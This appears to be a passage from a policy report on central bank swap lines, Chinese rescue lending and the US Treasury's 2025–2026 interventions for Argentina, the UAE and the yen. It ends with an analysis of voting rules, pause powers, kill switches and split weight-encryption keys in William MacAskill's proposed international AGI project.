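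Exclusion may still have led countries to hold more reserves than they otherwise would have. Simply comparing countries with and without swap lines cannot show this, because countries often sign swap agreements when they are losing reserves. Bahaj and colleagues avoided this problem by studying countries that came closer to a source of dollars only because another central bank had signed an agreement. For example, if Japan signs a line with the Fed, a country that already has a line with Japan gains indirect access to dollars without doing anything.

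They found 23 such events and compared each country with three similar ones whose position had not changed. Before the event, the two groups' reserves moved alike. Afterwards, the reserves of the countries with better access fell steadily relative to those of the other group. If access lowers reserves, then a lack of access probably keeps them higher. The sample is small, and it measures indirect access rather than refusal by the Fed, but this is better evidence than the timing of the global build-up.

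### The Chiang Mai arrangement

After Japan dropped its plan for an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997, Asian governments proceeded more cautiously. In May 2000, in Chiang Mai, Thailand, the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed with China, Japan and Korea to build a network of swap lines. In 2010 they merged these into a single $120 billion agreement, the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization, and in 2014 they doubled it to $240 billion. Members keep the money in their own reserves until a member asks to borrow.

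Members still need an IMF programme to borrow most of their allowance. The share they can borrow without one was 20 per cent in 2010, rose to 30 per cent in 2014 and has been 40 per cent since 2021. Indonesia, for example, can borrow about $9.1 billion of its $22.76 billion allowance on its own and needs an IMF programme for the other $13.7 billion.

Governments that had resented the IMF in 1997 gave it this role because China and Japan, which expected to be the main lenders, wanted somebody else to set and enforce conditions. Neither wanted to make such demands of its neighbours itself. The United States had used the IMF in the same way with Britain in 1976.

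The arrangement shares power better than the Fed's lines do. Members decide on loans by a two-thirds majority of weighted votes. China, including Hong Kong, and Japan each have about 28 per cent of the votes, so neither can approve or block a loan alone.

No member has ever borrowed from the Chiang Mai lines. In 2008 Korea preferred the Fed's $30 billion to the IMF or Chiang Mai. Japan has signed separate agreements to lend dollars to several neighbours, including one with Indonesia for exactly the amount Indonesia can borrow under Chiang Mai. A single lender can decide faster than Chiang Mai's thirteen governments and choose whom to help.

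The arrangement was a response to the events of 1997 and began eight years before the Fed's first refusals, so exclusion by the Fed did not create it. Finance ministers had agreed in principle to the 2010 merger in 2007, also before the refusals.

### Chinese swap lines

China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, began signing swap agreements during the 2008 crisis. By 2025 it had more than 40 partners and had promised over 4.5 trillion yuan (more than $600 billion), according to *Geopolitics of Central Bank Foreign Exchange Swap Line Networks* (Horváth, 2026). The official purpose is to encourage trade and investment in yuan. A Nigerian importer, for example, could pay a Chinese supplier with yuan that Nigeria's central bank had borrowed.

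The recipients look quite different from the Fed's. Goda, Mühlich and Fritz (2025), in *You are worth that to me*, collected 440 swap agreements that central banks signed or renewed between 2007 and 2023:

| | Fed lines | Chinese lines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements, including renewals | 68 | 128 |
| Recipients | 14 | 40 |
| Average income per person in recipient economies | $43,600 | $20,300 |
| Average size, as a share of the recipient's economy | 5.4% | 3.1% |

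Countries that were more open to foreign capital were more likely to get a Fed line, but openness made no difference to whether they got a Chinese one. China gave larger lines to countries it exported more to. Goda and colleagues describe a hierarchy with Fed dollars at the top, followed by dollars from other central banks such as Japan's, then yuan, then the currencies of smaller economies. The results for the Fed are less certain than 68 agreements would suggest, because the same fourteen recipients appear repeatedly.

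A swap line with China is weak evidence that the Fed had excluded a country. Ten of the Fed's fourteen partners, including Britain and Japan, also signed one. Of the seven countries the Fed is known to have refused in 2008, Chile, Iceland, Indonesia and Turkey later signed one, but the Dominican Republic, India and Peru did not. China offered lines widely for its own reasons, and most governments had little to lose by accepting.

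The pattern is much clearer among countries that borrowed. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks and colleagues, 2023) uses central banks' accounts and annual reports to identify 17 countries that had drawn on Chinese lines by 2021. Thirteen drew while in financial or economic distress, including Argentina, Egypt, Mongolia, Pakistan and Turkey, none of which had a Fed line in 2008 or 2020. The other four included Korea and Singapore, both partners of the Fed.

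### China as a second rescue lender

Horn and colleagues also counted emergency loans from Chinese state banks and companies. In total, China made 128 rescue loans worth $240 billion to 22 countries between 2000 and 2021. The central bank's swap lines supplied $170 billion, and state-owned banks and companies supplied the other $70 billion. That $70 billion includes about $9 billion that oil companies paid in advance for future deliveries, as the American government had done for Mexican oil in 1982.

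The total counts a loan again each time China renews it. A country that borrows $1 billion for a year and renews twice adds $3 billion to the total, although it never owes more than $1 billion. Without renewals, the total falls to about $100 billion. Chinese rescue lending since 2016 came to around 10 per cent of IMF commitments excluding renewals, compared with 34 per cent including them.

Most of the borrowers already owed a lot to Chinese banks, which had financed roads, power stations and other projects under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. The rescue loans often explicitly let them repay existing debts, including those to China. Horn and colleagues compare this to American lending in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s, when the Treasury favoured countries that owed money to American banks. This pattern is not enough to establish the lender's motive,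 which was also true of the Fed's choices in 2008.

The loans are expensive:

| Lender | Typical interest |
|---|---|
| Fed swap lines | About 0.25 percentage points above the market rate |
| IMF, ordinary loans | About 2% |
| Chinese swap lines | 2 to 4 points above the market rate in Shanghai |
| Chinese state banks | About 5% |

Risk explains part of the difference. The Fed lends mostly to rich countries for days or weeks, while China lends to countries close to default, and its swap loans last three and a half years on average, including renewals. Argentina paid 4 percentage points over the Shanghai interbank rate, Turkey and Mongolia paid 2, and Korea paid nothing extra. Chinese terms are broadly similar to those of past US Treasury rescues, which were also meant to cost more than IMF loans.

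The larger difference is that the People's Bank and most of its borrowers do not publish the terms of their swap lines. Most countries have also left these loans out of their public debt figures, because each loan formally lasts a year or less, but the borrowed yuan still count towards their published reserves. If a central bank has $5 billion and draws $3 billion from China, it can report $8 billion, although it owes $3 billion of that. Investors, and the IMF staff who judge whether a country can pay its debts, may then think the country is safer than it is. Since 2020 the World Bank has required countries to report swap debts that last more than a year in practice.

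The United States used the same device in its overnight swaps with Mexico in 1982 and in some loans from the ESF, which had to stay in an account at the Federal Reserve and only raised the borrower's reported reserves. But the American loans of 1995 and 2008 eventually came before Congress, and the Fed now reports its swap lending every week. China has no comparable legislature to demand the figures, so outsiders had to piece them together.

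It is also unclear how useful the yuan are. Argentina has a supplementary agreement that lets it exchange them for dollars and pay foreign creditors. Sri Lanka could reportedly use its line freely only while its reserves covered three months of imports, or about $4 billion. Its reserves fell below that level before it defaulted in April 2022, so it could not use the line freely when it most needed the money.

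By lending this way, China bypasses the IMF, as the United States has done. China has about 6 per cent of the IMF's votes and no practical way to override the Fund, so lending on its own is more attractive. This lending may be worse for the IMF than the Fed's 2008 swap lines were, since those had the managing director's approval and went to countries with sound finances.

### Do bilateral lines replace the IMF?

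Bahaj and colleagues counted 177 active lines at the end of 2025, between countries that produce 81 per cent of the world's output. The money committed to these lines was well above what the IMF could lend. The researchers call this, in a sense, a retreat from the multilateral system that governments designed at Bretton Woods.

An agreement among several countries is counted once for every pair, so the thirteen Chiang Mai countries alone make 13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 connections under an arrangement that nobody has used. Bilateral agreements still account for almost all the growth since 2010, but much of the money links rich economies whose banks need dollars for a few weeks, and the IMF was never equipped to provide that kind of short-term funding.

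The network can also supply dollars to banks in countries that have no line with the Fed. Bahaj and colleagues give the example of a Korean bank that needs dollars when Korea has no such line. The Bank of Korea borrows yen from the Bank of Japan and lends them to the Korean bank, which swaps them for dollars with a Japanese bank. The Japanese bank can get those dollars from the Bank of Japan, which gets them from the Fed.

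This chain limits how expensive dollars can become. Suppose the Fed's line costs 0.25 percentage points more than the market rate for dollars, and the Japanese line costs 0.5 points more than the market rate for yen. The extra cost of turning won into dollars should then stay below

0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 percentage points.

If the cost rose above this limit, banks could borrow dollars through the two lines and lend them at a profit until the cost came down. In practice the cost can exceed the limit, because banks cannot always trade enough to bring it down. In data on 42 countries, the largest gaps did tend to be smaller for those closer to the Fed in the network.

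Indirect access is less secure than a direct line, because every central bank in the chain has to keep lending. Bahaj and colleagues calculate that if China's central bank had cancelled all its lines in December 2025, twelve countries with 24 per cent of world output would have lost their path to the dollar. Most of that output is presumably China's. The chain also needs a private bank willing to trade in the middle, and there may not be one in a worldwide panic like that of 2008.

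Bahaj and colleagues show that lines replace reserves, and suggest that countries losing reserves seek lines partly to avoid the stigma of the IMF. None of this directly tests whether lines replace IMF loans, but one could test it by repeating their comparison with requests for IMF loans in place of reserves.

Chinese credit lines can serve as an alternative to IMF loans or a supplement to them. Turkey, which has not had an IMF programme since 2008, drew on its Chinese line during the 2021 currency crisis, which may have helped it avoid the IMF. Egypt signed its Chinese line in December 2016, a few weeks after the IMF approved a $12 billion loan, and used both. In 2023 Argentina used yuan from China to make some of its IMF repayments. A government with enough bilateral credit can avoid the IMF for a time, but most of China's distressed borrowers have ended up owing money to both China and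 the IMF.

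## 2025–2026: Argentina, the Gulf states and the yen

When Argentina turned to the US Treasury in September 2025, it already owed the IMF more than any other country and had also borrowed from China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) had not lent to a foreign government since 2002, when it lent Uruguay $1.5 billion. Within a year of Argentina's request, the Treasury had used the fund for Argentina and for the Japanese yen, and had discussed using it for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). All three governments were on good terms with the Trump administration, but only Argentina was running short of dollars.

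### Argentina's loan before an election

Javier Milei won Argentina's presidency in November 2023 on a promise of free-market reform. In September 2025 his party did much worse than expected in provincial elections. Investors thought it might also lose the midterm elections on 26 October, which would endanger the reforms, so they sold pesos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered help that month and announced a $20 billion swap line on 9 October. The support took several forms:

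| Form of support | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap line from the ESF | $20 billion | Argentina drew $2.5 billion in October and repaid it in December |
| Purchases of pesos by the ESF | Not disclosed | The fund held no pesos by the end of December |
| Sale of SDRs to Argentina | $872 million | Completed in October |
| Private loans that the Treasury hoped to arrange | $20 billion | By late November, three banks were reportedly considering about $5 billion |

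The swap line alone equaled more than half of the fund's liquid assets, which totaled about $35 billion that September, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Buying pesos was riskier than lending through the swap line. In a swap, Argentina's central bank promises to return the dollars at the original exchange rate, but nobody makes that promise when the Treasury buys pesos from investors. If the Treasury spent $100 million at 1,400 pesos to the dollar and the rate then went to 1,600, its pesos would be worth $87.5 million. Buying pesos works faster, because the purchases themselves push the peso up. They also give dollars to anyone who wants to get out of pesos, at a price the Treasury is supporting.

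According to the New York Fed's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, the Treasury bought pesos in the ordinary currency market and in the "Blue Chip Swap" market (unrelated to swap lines), where investors buy a security in Argentina for pesos and sell it abroad for dollars.

The legal basis was the same permissive statute that Clinton used for Mexico. Argentina had the $2.5 billion for less than three months, so the President did not have to give Congress the notice that longer loans require.

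### What the IMF programme contributed

The American support fitted awkwardly with Argentina's $20 billion IMF programme, agreed in April 2025. Argentina had promised the IMF that it would move to a floating exchange rate, and the US Treasury was now helping it to keep the peso inside a band. The two aims were compatible if investors were panicking briefly, because Argentina could reasonably wait for calmer conditions to float the peso. If the peso was overvalued, the American dollars would have run out just like Argentina's own.

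The IMF could not easily have provided the money instead. It had already lent Argentina so much that the Congressional Research Service questioned whether the fund would lend more. This fits McDowell's view that the United States lends directly when the IMF can't offer enough. His explanation also involves a threat to the American financial system, which was missing in this case, since Argentina's earlier crises had mostly stayed in Argentina.

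In 1995 Mexico could draw American money only while it kept to its IMF programme. Outsiders can't tell whether Argentina accepted a similar condition, because the American and Argentine governments have kept their agreement secret. If it didn't, Argentina could get dollars from the United States even if it broke its IMF programme, so it had less reason to keep to it.

### Who paid the Treasury back?

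Argentina's central bank, the BCRA (2026), announced on 9 January that it had settled the swap in December. Bessent wrote that the loan had earned American taxpayers tens of millions of dollars. Ordinary interest could plausibly account for that, since $2.5 billion at 5 per cent a year earns about $21 million in two months.

An anonymous central bank official told the Buenos Aires Times, in *Argentina used multilateral funds to repay US$2.5 billion US swap*, that the dollars for the repayment came from a multilateral lender other than the IMF. The official would not name the lender. No second source supports this account, neither the central bank nor the lender had announced the loan, and the central bank's own statement gives no source for the money. The report is still credible because Argentina was short of dollars that month. It also had to pay bondholders $4.3 billion in January, and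 it borrowed $3 billion from six international banks to help do so.

If the official was right, Argentina's repayment to the United States moved the risk from the US Treasury to the members of another institution and did not reduce Argentina's debt. Britain did something similar openly in 1965, when it used an IMF loan to repay the central banks that had supported sterling. In Argentina's case, the governments that own the lender may have financed the exit from an American rescue without their taxpayers hearing of it.

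### The Treasury's defence and the objections in Congress

The Treasury defended the loan in a letter of 20 January 2026 to Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It wrote that it had acted at a moment of "acute, short-term, and urgent illiquidity pressure" (quoted in Warren's reply, Senate Banking Committee 2026). Bessent had made a broader case in October, calling Argentina's reforms systemically important and a stable Argentina a strategic interest of the United States. He also worried about Chinese-linked ports and military bases there.

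The argument from urgency has some merit. Argentina's central bank had been selling dollars at a rate it could not sustain, and it repaid the American money within three months, as a lender of last resort hopes. But the markets recovered after Milei's party won on 26 October, so the election result, rather than the loan, may have ended the run.

In mid-October, President Trump tied US support for Argentina to Milei's election result, saying, "If he loses, we are not going to be generous with Argentina." Warren believes that the bailout and this threat largely explain his party's victory. The party did beat some pollsters' expectations, which is consistent with her view but falls well short of proving it.

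The threat also made the loan less useful to Argentina before the vote. Investors already feared that a defeat would end the reforms, and now it would end American support too, so a bad poll gave them a second reason to sell. A lender that wants to calm a market normally removes conditions whose outcome investors can't predict.

Members of Congress had other complaints. Some represented farmers who compete with Argentina to sell soybeans, or ranchers who feared imports of Argentine beef. Others objected that the loan protected private investors and put public money at risk in a country that has defaulted nine times. Members introduced a Senate bill to stop the ESF from supporting Argentina and three House bills to spend the money at home.

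The complaint about secrecy had the widest implications. In December, Warren asked the Treasury for the agreement and for details of the peso and SDR transactions, but she said she received no meaningful answer. In February, she asked Bessent to cancel the $20 billion line, which was still open at the end of July.

### The United Arab Emirates asks for a swap line

The war between the United States and Iran led to the UAE's request. Iran had damaged Emirati energy facilities and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which cut the UAE's dollar income from oil. The UAE fixes the value of its currency, the dirham, to the dollar, so its central bank has to supply dollars at the fixed rate to anyone who wants to exchange dirhams. A long closure could therefore drain its reserves.

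Fortune (2026) reported on 20 April that the UAE was not in crisis but wanted a swap line in case the war caused a deeper downturn. Emirati officials reminded the Americans that the United States had started the war, and said they might have to use Chinese yuan for oil transactions if dollars ran short.

Trump said on 21 April that he was considering a swap line. The next day Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that several allies in the Gulf and Asia had asked for one (Reuters, *Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines*, 2026). He said swap lines keep order in dollar markets and "prevent the sale of the U.S. assets in a disorderly way" (Treasury & Risk, 2026). By his argument, the line would protect the United States, because a government that can borrow dollars has less need to sell off American securities.

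However, the Federal Reserve already has a tool for this, as Mark Sobel, a former Treasury official, points out in OMFIF's *US-UAE swap would be political, not financial*. Its FIMA repo facility lends dollars to foreign authorities against Treasury securities. Bessent's reason still has some force, because the facility would not help with shares, property or other assets that a Gulf state might sell. But Sobel concludes that the UAE had plenty of money and wanted a public sign of American support.

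The choice between a Treasury line and a Federal Reserve line mattered more for the UAE than it had for Argentina. The administration controlled only the Treasury line, which would have been quick to arrange but too small to make much difference. The UAE's own reserves were far larger than the ESF, according to Semafor's *Questions swirl over UAE currency swap* (2026). On the July figures, the fund would have only about $15 billion in liquid assets left if Mexico and Argentina drew their lines in full.

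A Federal Reserve line could have been as large as the committee liked, but it would have departed sharply from practice. In 2008 and 2020 the Fed lent to emerging markets during worldwide panics, and it chose countries whose troubles might spread. There was no such panic in April 2026. Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to chair the Fed, told senators that week that the Fed should not be strictly independent in "international finance". Axios, in *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026), took this to mean that he would work more closely with the administration on swap lines. Sobel instead reads Warsh as a defender of keeping politics out of the Fed's decisions.

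Neither line seems to have come about. The National's *What are currency swap lines and how do they work* (2026) still described a line as possible on 10 May and called the Treasury the likelier source. The ESF's accounts for 31 July show agreements only with Mexico and Argentina, and neither government appears to have announced a line by early December. The UAE had itself given Bahrain a swap line, which Bahrain had not used, according to Zawya's *Bahrain has not used UAE swap, in talks over F1 race*.

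### Buying yen together with Japan

On 31 July 2026 the United States bought yen jointly with Japan's government. Unlike the 1995 rescue, the purchase involved no loan and no conditions. Japan had about $1 trillion in reserves and needed no help from the IMF, so the purchase did not bypass the IMF as the Argentine loan did.

The yen had fallen to almost 164 to the dollar in late July, its weakest in about 40 years, largely because interest rates were much lower in Japan than in the United States. On 30 July the New York Fed asked banks for prices on the yen, which traders understand as a warning that it may buy. The purchases, according to the Japanese data in Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026) and the American figure in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Sold Euros to Buy 79.4 Billion Yen on July 31* (2026), were as follows:

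| Date | Japan (billion yen) | United States (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 7,980 | 0 |
| 31 July | 5,550 | 79.4 |
| 3 August | 1,870 | 0 |
| Total | 15,400 | 79.4 |

Japan spent about $97 billion and the United States about $500 million, roughly half of one per cent of the combined total. Manur (2026) recounts in *Washington Assumes the Burden of a Sliding Yen* that Bessent's notepad had been photographed at Camp David that day, with a reminder to buy $5 billion to $10 billion of yen. The actual US purchase, which the New York Fed disclosed in November, was at most a tenth of that.

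The purchase was so small that it could work only as a signal. Bessent told a House committee in September that this was its purpose, according to *重磅内幕曝光！美日近30年首次联手“救日元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. He also argued that a stronger yen helps American exporters. The US had a more immediate interest too, because Japan is the largest foreign holder of US government debt, and if it had to sell much of it to buy yen, American borrowing costs would probably rise.

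The yen strengthened to about 155 on 3 August and briefly to 152 in September. By November it was back at about 158, because the gap in interest rates had not closed.

This was legally the least controversial of the three uses of the fund. Congress created the ESF to trade currencies, and the Treasury described the yen's movements as disorderly, which is close to the wording of the 1976 law. Warren still asked for a legal justification in a second letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), and worried about the cost to taxpayers if Japan could not repay. But the Treasury had bought the yen outright, so Japan had nothing to repay. The risk to the fund was that the yen would fall, and a drop of 3 per cent against the euro would cost it about $15 million.

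Her complaint about the euro was stronger. The Treasury paid for the yen by selling euros from the ESF. Neither the Treasury nor the New York Fed told the European Central Bank beforehand, although Western central banks had given each other such warnings for decades. The sum was too small to harm the euro, but the United States had coordinated closely with one ally while ignoring an established courtesy to others.

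### The argument over the FIMA cap

On 2 August Bessent wrote that the Federal Reserve should raise the FIMA facility's limit of $60 billion per borrower "in the coming months". The next day Japan's Finance Ministry announced plans to use the facility, as ANI reported in *Japan, US Coordinated Yen Intervention; More Action Possible* (2026). At the existing limit, the facility could have financed just over 60 per cent of what Japan spent in those three days.

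Japan would borrow dollars against its Treasury securities and sell the dollars for yen. It would not be selling the securities, so the intervention would not push down their prices. But Japan would no longer have the dollars when the loan fell due. It could renew the loan for as long as the Fed agreed. After that, it would have to sell the securities or buy dollars with yen, which would undo the intervention. Japan would be using the facility to postpone that choice, hoping that the yen recovered first.

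Bessent publicly argued that the bond market had grown since the Fed launched the facility, according to Reuters' *US Treasury's Bessent* (2026). This is fair, since a fixed limit shrinks relative to a growing market. He could also have said that the Fed created the facility in 2020 to stop foreign governments from dumping Treasuries, which he also wanted to prevent.

The objection is that in 2020 those governments needed cash in a panic, whereas in 2026 one government was choosing to defend an exchange rate. The economist Maurice Obstfeld wrote that the facility was not meant for defending an exchange rate unless financial stability was in immediate danger. Money, Banking and Financial Markets, which quotes him, adds that the Fed creates the dollars it lends, so a higher cap would give a foreign government short-term control of the Fed's balance sheet. Because the Fed would be raising the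 cap at the Treasury's request, the article recalls Broaddus's 1995 complaint about a raid on the Fed's independence.

A higher limit also had practical drawbacks. Warsh, who became chairman in May, wanted a smaller balance sheet, and heavy borrowing would enlarge it. Derby (2026) reported in *Bessent's call to upsize Fed foreign lending facility may not be risk-free* that analysts at the investment firm Evercore ISI thought relying on a capped facility might tempt traders to test what Japan would do when it reached the cap. That is a reason not to advertise the facility at all, and it would apply to any new limit too.

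The three members of the FOMC's Foreign Currency Subcommittee (the chairman and vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and the president of the New York Fed) could approve the increase. A majority of the full FOMC could take this power back, but in practice they would have to overrule their own chairman in public.

The Fed does not appear to have raised the cap by early December 2026. Japan did not draw on the facility for its purchases that summer. The Fed put none of its own money into the yen. The New York Fed acted only as the Treasury's agent, as Dey (2026) notes in *US Treasury bought yen in July; Fed made no solo FX interventions*.

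### Does need still decide who gets help?

For a long time, need alone has not been enough to obtain an ESF loan. Between 2002 and 2025 the fund lent nothing to foreign governments, although those years included two worldwide crises and defaults such as Sri Lanka's in 2022. Argentina had a president whom Trump liked, an election three weeks away and Chinese investments that Washington wanted to displace, but it was not obviously in more trouble than every country that went without a loan.

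Friendship with the United States has not guaranteed substantial support either. The UAE was an ally at war with the same enemy and had the public sympathy of the President and the Treasury Secretary, but it apparently still has no swap line. Support for Japan amounted to a symbolic half a billion dollars. These cases suggest that political alignment now decides whose requests the Treasury takes seriously, while need still affects how much money it provides. However, only one country has borrowed, so this is a guess from very little evidence.

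Testing it would require looking at countries that were short of dollars and out of favour in Washington. When Bessent described the requests to senators, he mentioned only allies, and the Treasury has not published a list of the countries that asked. Researchers had the same problem with the Federal Reserve's refusals in 2008.

Political considerations also played a role before this administration. The Federal Reserve took diplomatic advice in 2008 when it chose four emerging markets for swap lines, but it could also cite a worldwide panic and the size of those economies. In the Argentine case, the US president publicly tied the money to an election result, which was new. The change has so far been confined to the Treasury. The Federal Reserve's standing swap lines still serve the same five central banks, and at the end of 2025 only the ECB was using one, for $481 million.

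### Swap lines as a tool of foreign policy

Some people think the United States should use swap lines this way more often. Dezenski (2026) argues in *This Economic Weapon Is Worth Congress's Attention* that they cost almost nothing, earn interest and might have helped break up OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel that the UAE had long belonged to. She wants Congress to loosen the rules that limit them.

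China's lending strengthens her case, because a government in trouble can already borrow from Beijing at a high price and on secret terms, and an American offer gives it an alternative. There is also a democratic argument that, since every large rescue helps some countries and not others, an elected administration has a better claim to decide which ones than a committee of central bankers who prefer to avoid diplomatic questions.

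The claim that the lines cost almost nothing is the weak point, because it leaves out the risk of default. Even if the Treasury made $50 million on its $2.5 billion loan to Argentina, a generous reading of "tens of millions", a 2 per cent chance of losing the whole loan would have wiped out the expected profit. If the Treasury could have recovered half the loan after a default, the figure would be about 4 per cent. Few investors that October would have put Argentina's default risk so low. The loan may still have been worth making, but only for its political benefits, which are much harder to measure than interest.

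Sobel's main worry is that if a rich country such as the UAE got a line for political reasons, weaker allies would soon ask too, and the Treasury would have to choose among them. Investors would notice whom it refused. The Fed's officials feared the same "pile on" in 2008, but they could answer that they lent only in emergencies to sound economies. The Treasury could not give an ally that answer if it had been lending for political reasons.

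The Emirati remark about the yuan hinted at a move towards China. If such hints help a country get dollars, other governments will learn to make them. Sobel doubts that the yuan can replace the dollar while China restricts the movement of capital, so the threat may be partly a bluff. But officials in Washington who want to defend the dollar's position can't be sure of that, which gives a borrower some bargaining power that Mexico did not have in 1995.

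Congress could limit the political use of the fund without ending it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require the Treasury to brief committees within a week of any new agreement, publish the terms, and seek approval for loans above a certain size. Congress could also shorten the period after which the President must justify a loan from six months to one or two. Under a one-month limit, the President would have had to justify Argentina's drawing.

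## 2025–2026: Plans for an AGI consortium and who decides in an emergency

No AGI consortium exists. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations were still calling on states to rein in the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement* but wanted practical solutions.

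The IMF has lending rules, a board and decades of practice, so anyone can compare what the United States did in a crisis with what the rules required. An AGI consortium exists only in proposals, and most of them cover ownership and votes in more depth than emergencies. Still, a few are detailed enough for readers to work out who could quickly order a pause or release a model, and whose agreement they would need.

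### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought. It includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further, according to its introduction to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

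The plan has nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan does too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Members would need the project's permission to train any of their own models using more than 10²⁷ calculations.

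Votes follow equity, and MacAskill divides the equity into four parts:

- The United States gets 52 per cent.
- The eight other founders get 15 per cent between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, get 10 per cent.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries can vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. At the IMF, it has about a sixth of the votes and needs allies even to approve a loan. MacAskill defends the American majority as realistic, because the likely alternative is an American project in which other countries have no votes. The aim is to give them real influence over a few major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

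### Counting to two-thirds

If every share carries a vote, the United States (52 per cent) and the eight other founders (15 per cent) together have 67 per cent of the votes, a third of a point more than they need. The eight average 1.9 points each, so if an average-sized founder dropped out, the rest would need votes from other shareholders.

But company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the total would fall to 77, and the United States would have

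52 / 77 = 67.5 per cent,

which is enough by itself. This is close to an extreme case. The United States reaches two-thirds when the total falls to 78, so companies would have to hold at least 22 of the 23 points. Shares that nobody has bought yet would have the same effect, however. Because the project sells them in stages, the United States might well have two-thirds of the votes on the day it opens.

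MacAskill also does not specify whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10 per cent. If they can't, the United States needs only 12 of the 23 points to be unsold or held by companies.

| Shares that count | Total | United States | United States and eight other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
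| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The draft treaty makes "vote share" proportional to equity and gives companies no votes, but it does not specify whether the total includes all equity or only equity that carries votes. Counting only voting equity seems the more natural reading, and it favours the United States.

This would matter less if the founders' test applied, since any four founders could then block a major decision however the votes were counted. MacAskill includes that test in the proposal but omits it from the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight in an informal draft. But amending the treaty is a major decision, so under the treaty's wording a United States with 67.5 per cent of the votes could rewrite the rules alone. The others could never amend the treaty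 without the United States, because even with every remaining share they would have only 48 per cent.

### A pause, a theft and an urgent release

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including the choice of company, the limits on what values the AI is given, and the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Everything else is ordinary. Applied to three emergencies, the rules give quite different answers:

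| Emergency | Closest rule | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training looks dangerous, and somebody wants to pause | None, so an ordinary decision | The United States |
| Somebody steals the weights | Tightening security is ordinary; punishing a country by removing its good standing is major | The United States for the first, two-thirds for the second |
| A cyberattack is under way, and a new model could help to stop it | "When to deploy a model" is major | Two-thirds |

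The United States could therefore stop a training run alone but would need support to release a model, at least if all equity counts. Making release harder than stopping is sensible if a mistaken release does more harm than a mistaken pause. But if the allies thought a run was dangerous and Washington disagreed, they would lose the vote even if they all voted together.

A developer can use a new model internally for months, for example to speed up its own research, before any customer sees it. If "deploy" doesn't cover internal use, the United States could approve that use by simple majority, even though some of the worst risks might arise at that stage.

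Neither the proposal nor the draft treaty contains an emergency procedure. They give nobody the authority to act before a vote, set no deadline for the board to meet, and don't make emergency measures expire unless members renew them. The closest thing is a "responsible scaling policy", which two-thirds of the votes must approve. AI companies use such policies to commit in advance to precautions, including a pause, when a model reaches a specified level of ability. A good policy could settle many arguments before an emergency, but somebody would still have to judge whether the model had reached that level, and by default that judgment is also an ordinary decision.

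Another note in the same series proposes a plan that does have a trigger and a time limit. When AI crossed defined thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Those countries would then have a say before the most important decisions, but only if the United States chose to pause.

### Kill switches and divided weights

In addition to votes, MacAskill's plan would restrain the United States by putting half of the project's computing power there and half in other founding countries. The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use, in case the United States created AGI and then seized the data centres.

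If each leader can use the switches alone, New Zealand, with perhaps a fraction of one per cent of the votes, could stop the project in minutes. That would be a stronger emergency power than anything in the voting rules, but it would also expose the project to a mistake or a threat by any one of nine governments. If several leaders have to agree, the switches are safer but slower to use. MacAskill does not choose between these versions, and the draft treaty does not mention the switches. Restarting would presumably be an ordinary decision, so the United States could order it straight after an ally had shut the project down.

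The second safeguard is to encrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible, and divide the key among the nine founders so that at least six must agree to unlock them. In the standard method, the key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five, and each founder receives one other point on the curve. Six points determine the polynomial, while five reveal nothing about the key. Unless the rules gave Washington a veto, any six of its allies could therefore unlock the model without it.

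This protects a stored model better than a running one. A computer needs usable weights to run the model, so once the founders had unlocked them in an American data centre, they would be relying on the security of that building and its chips. The kill switches have a similar weakness, because a government that controls a building can try to disconnect them. Both safeguards also work only by denying use of the model, so they could stop the United States from using it alone but could not make the United States share it.

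MacAskill suggests that chip-producing allies could also press the United States to join by threatening to withhold processors or the machines that make them. This might work in a year-long negotiation, but it would do little in an emergency that lasts a week, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

### What happened to the American majority in Intelsat

MacAskill based the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how they divided control.

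Votes depended on expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network. For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points, which required at least some European votes.

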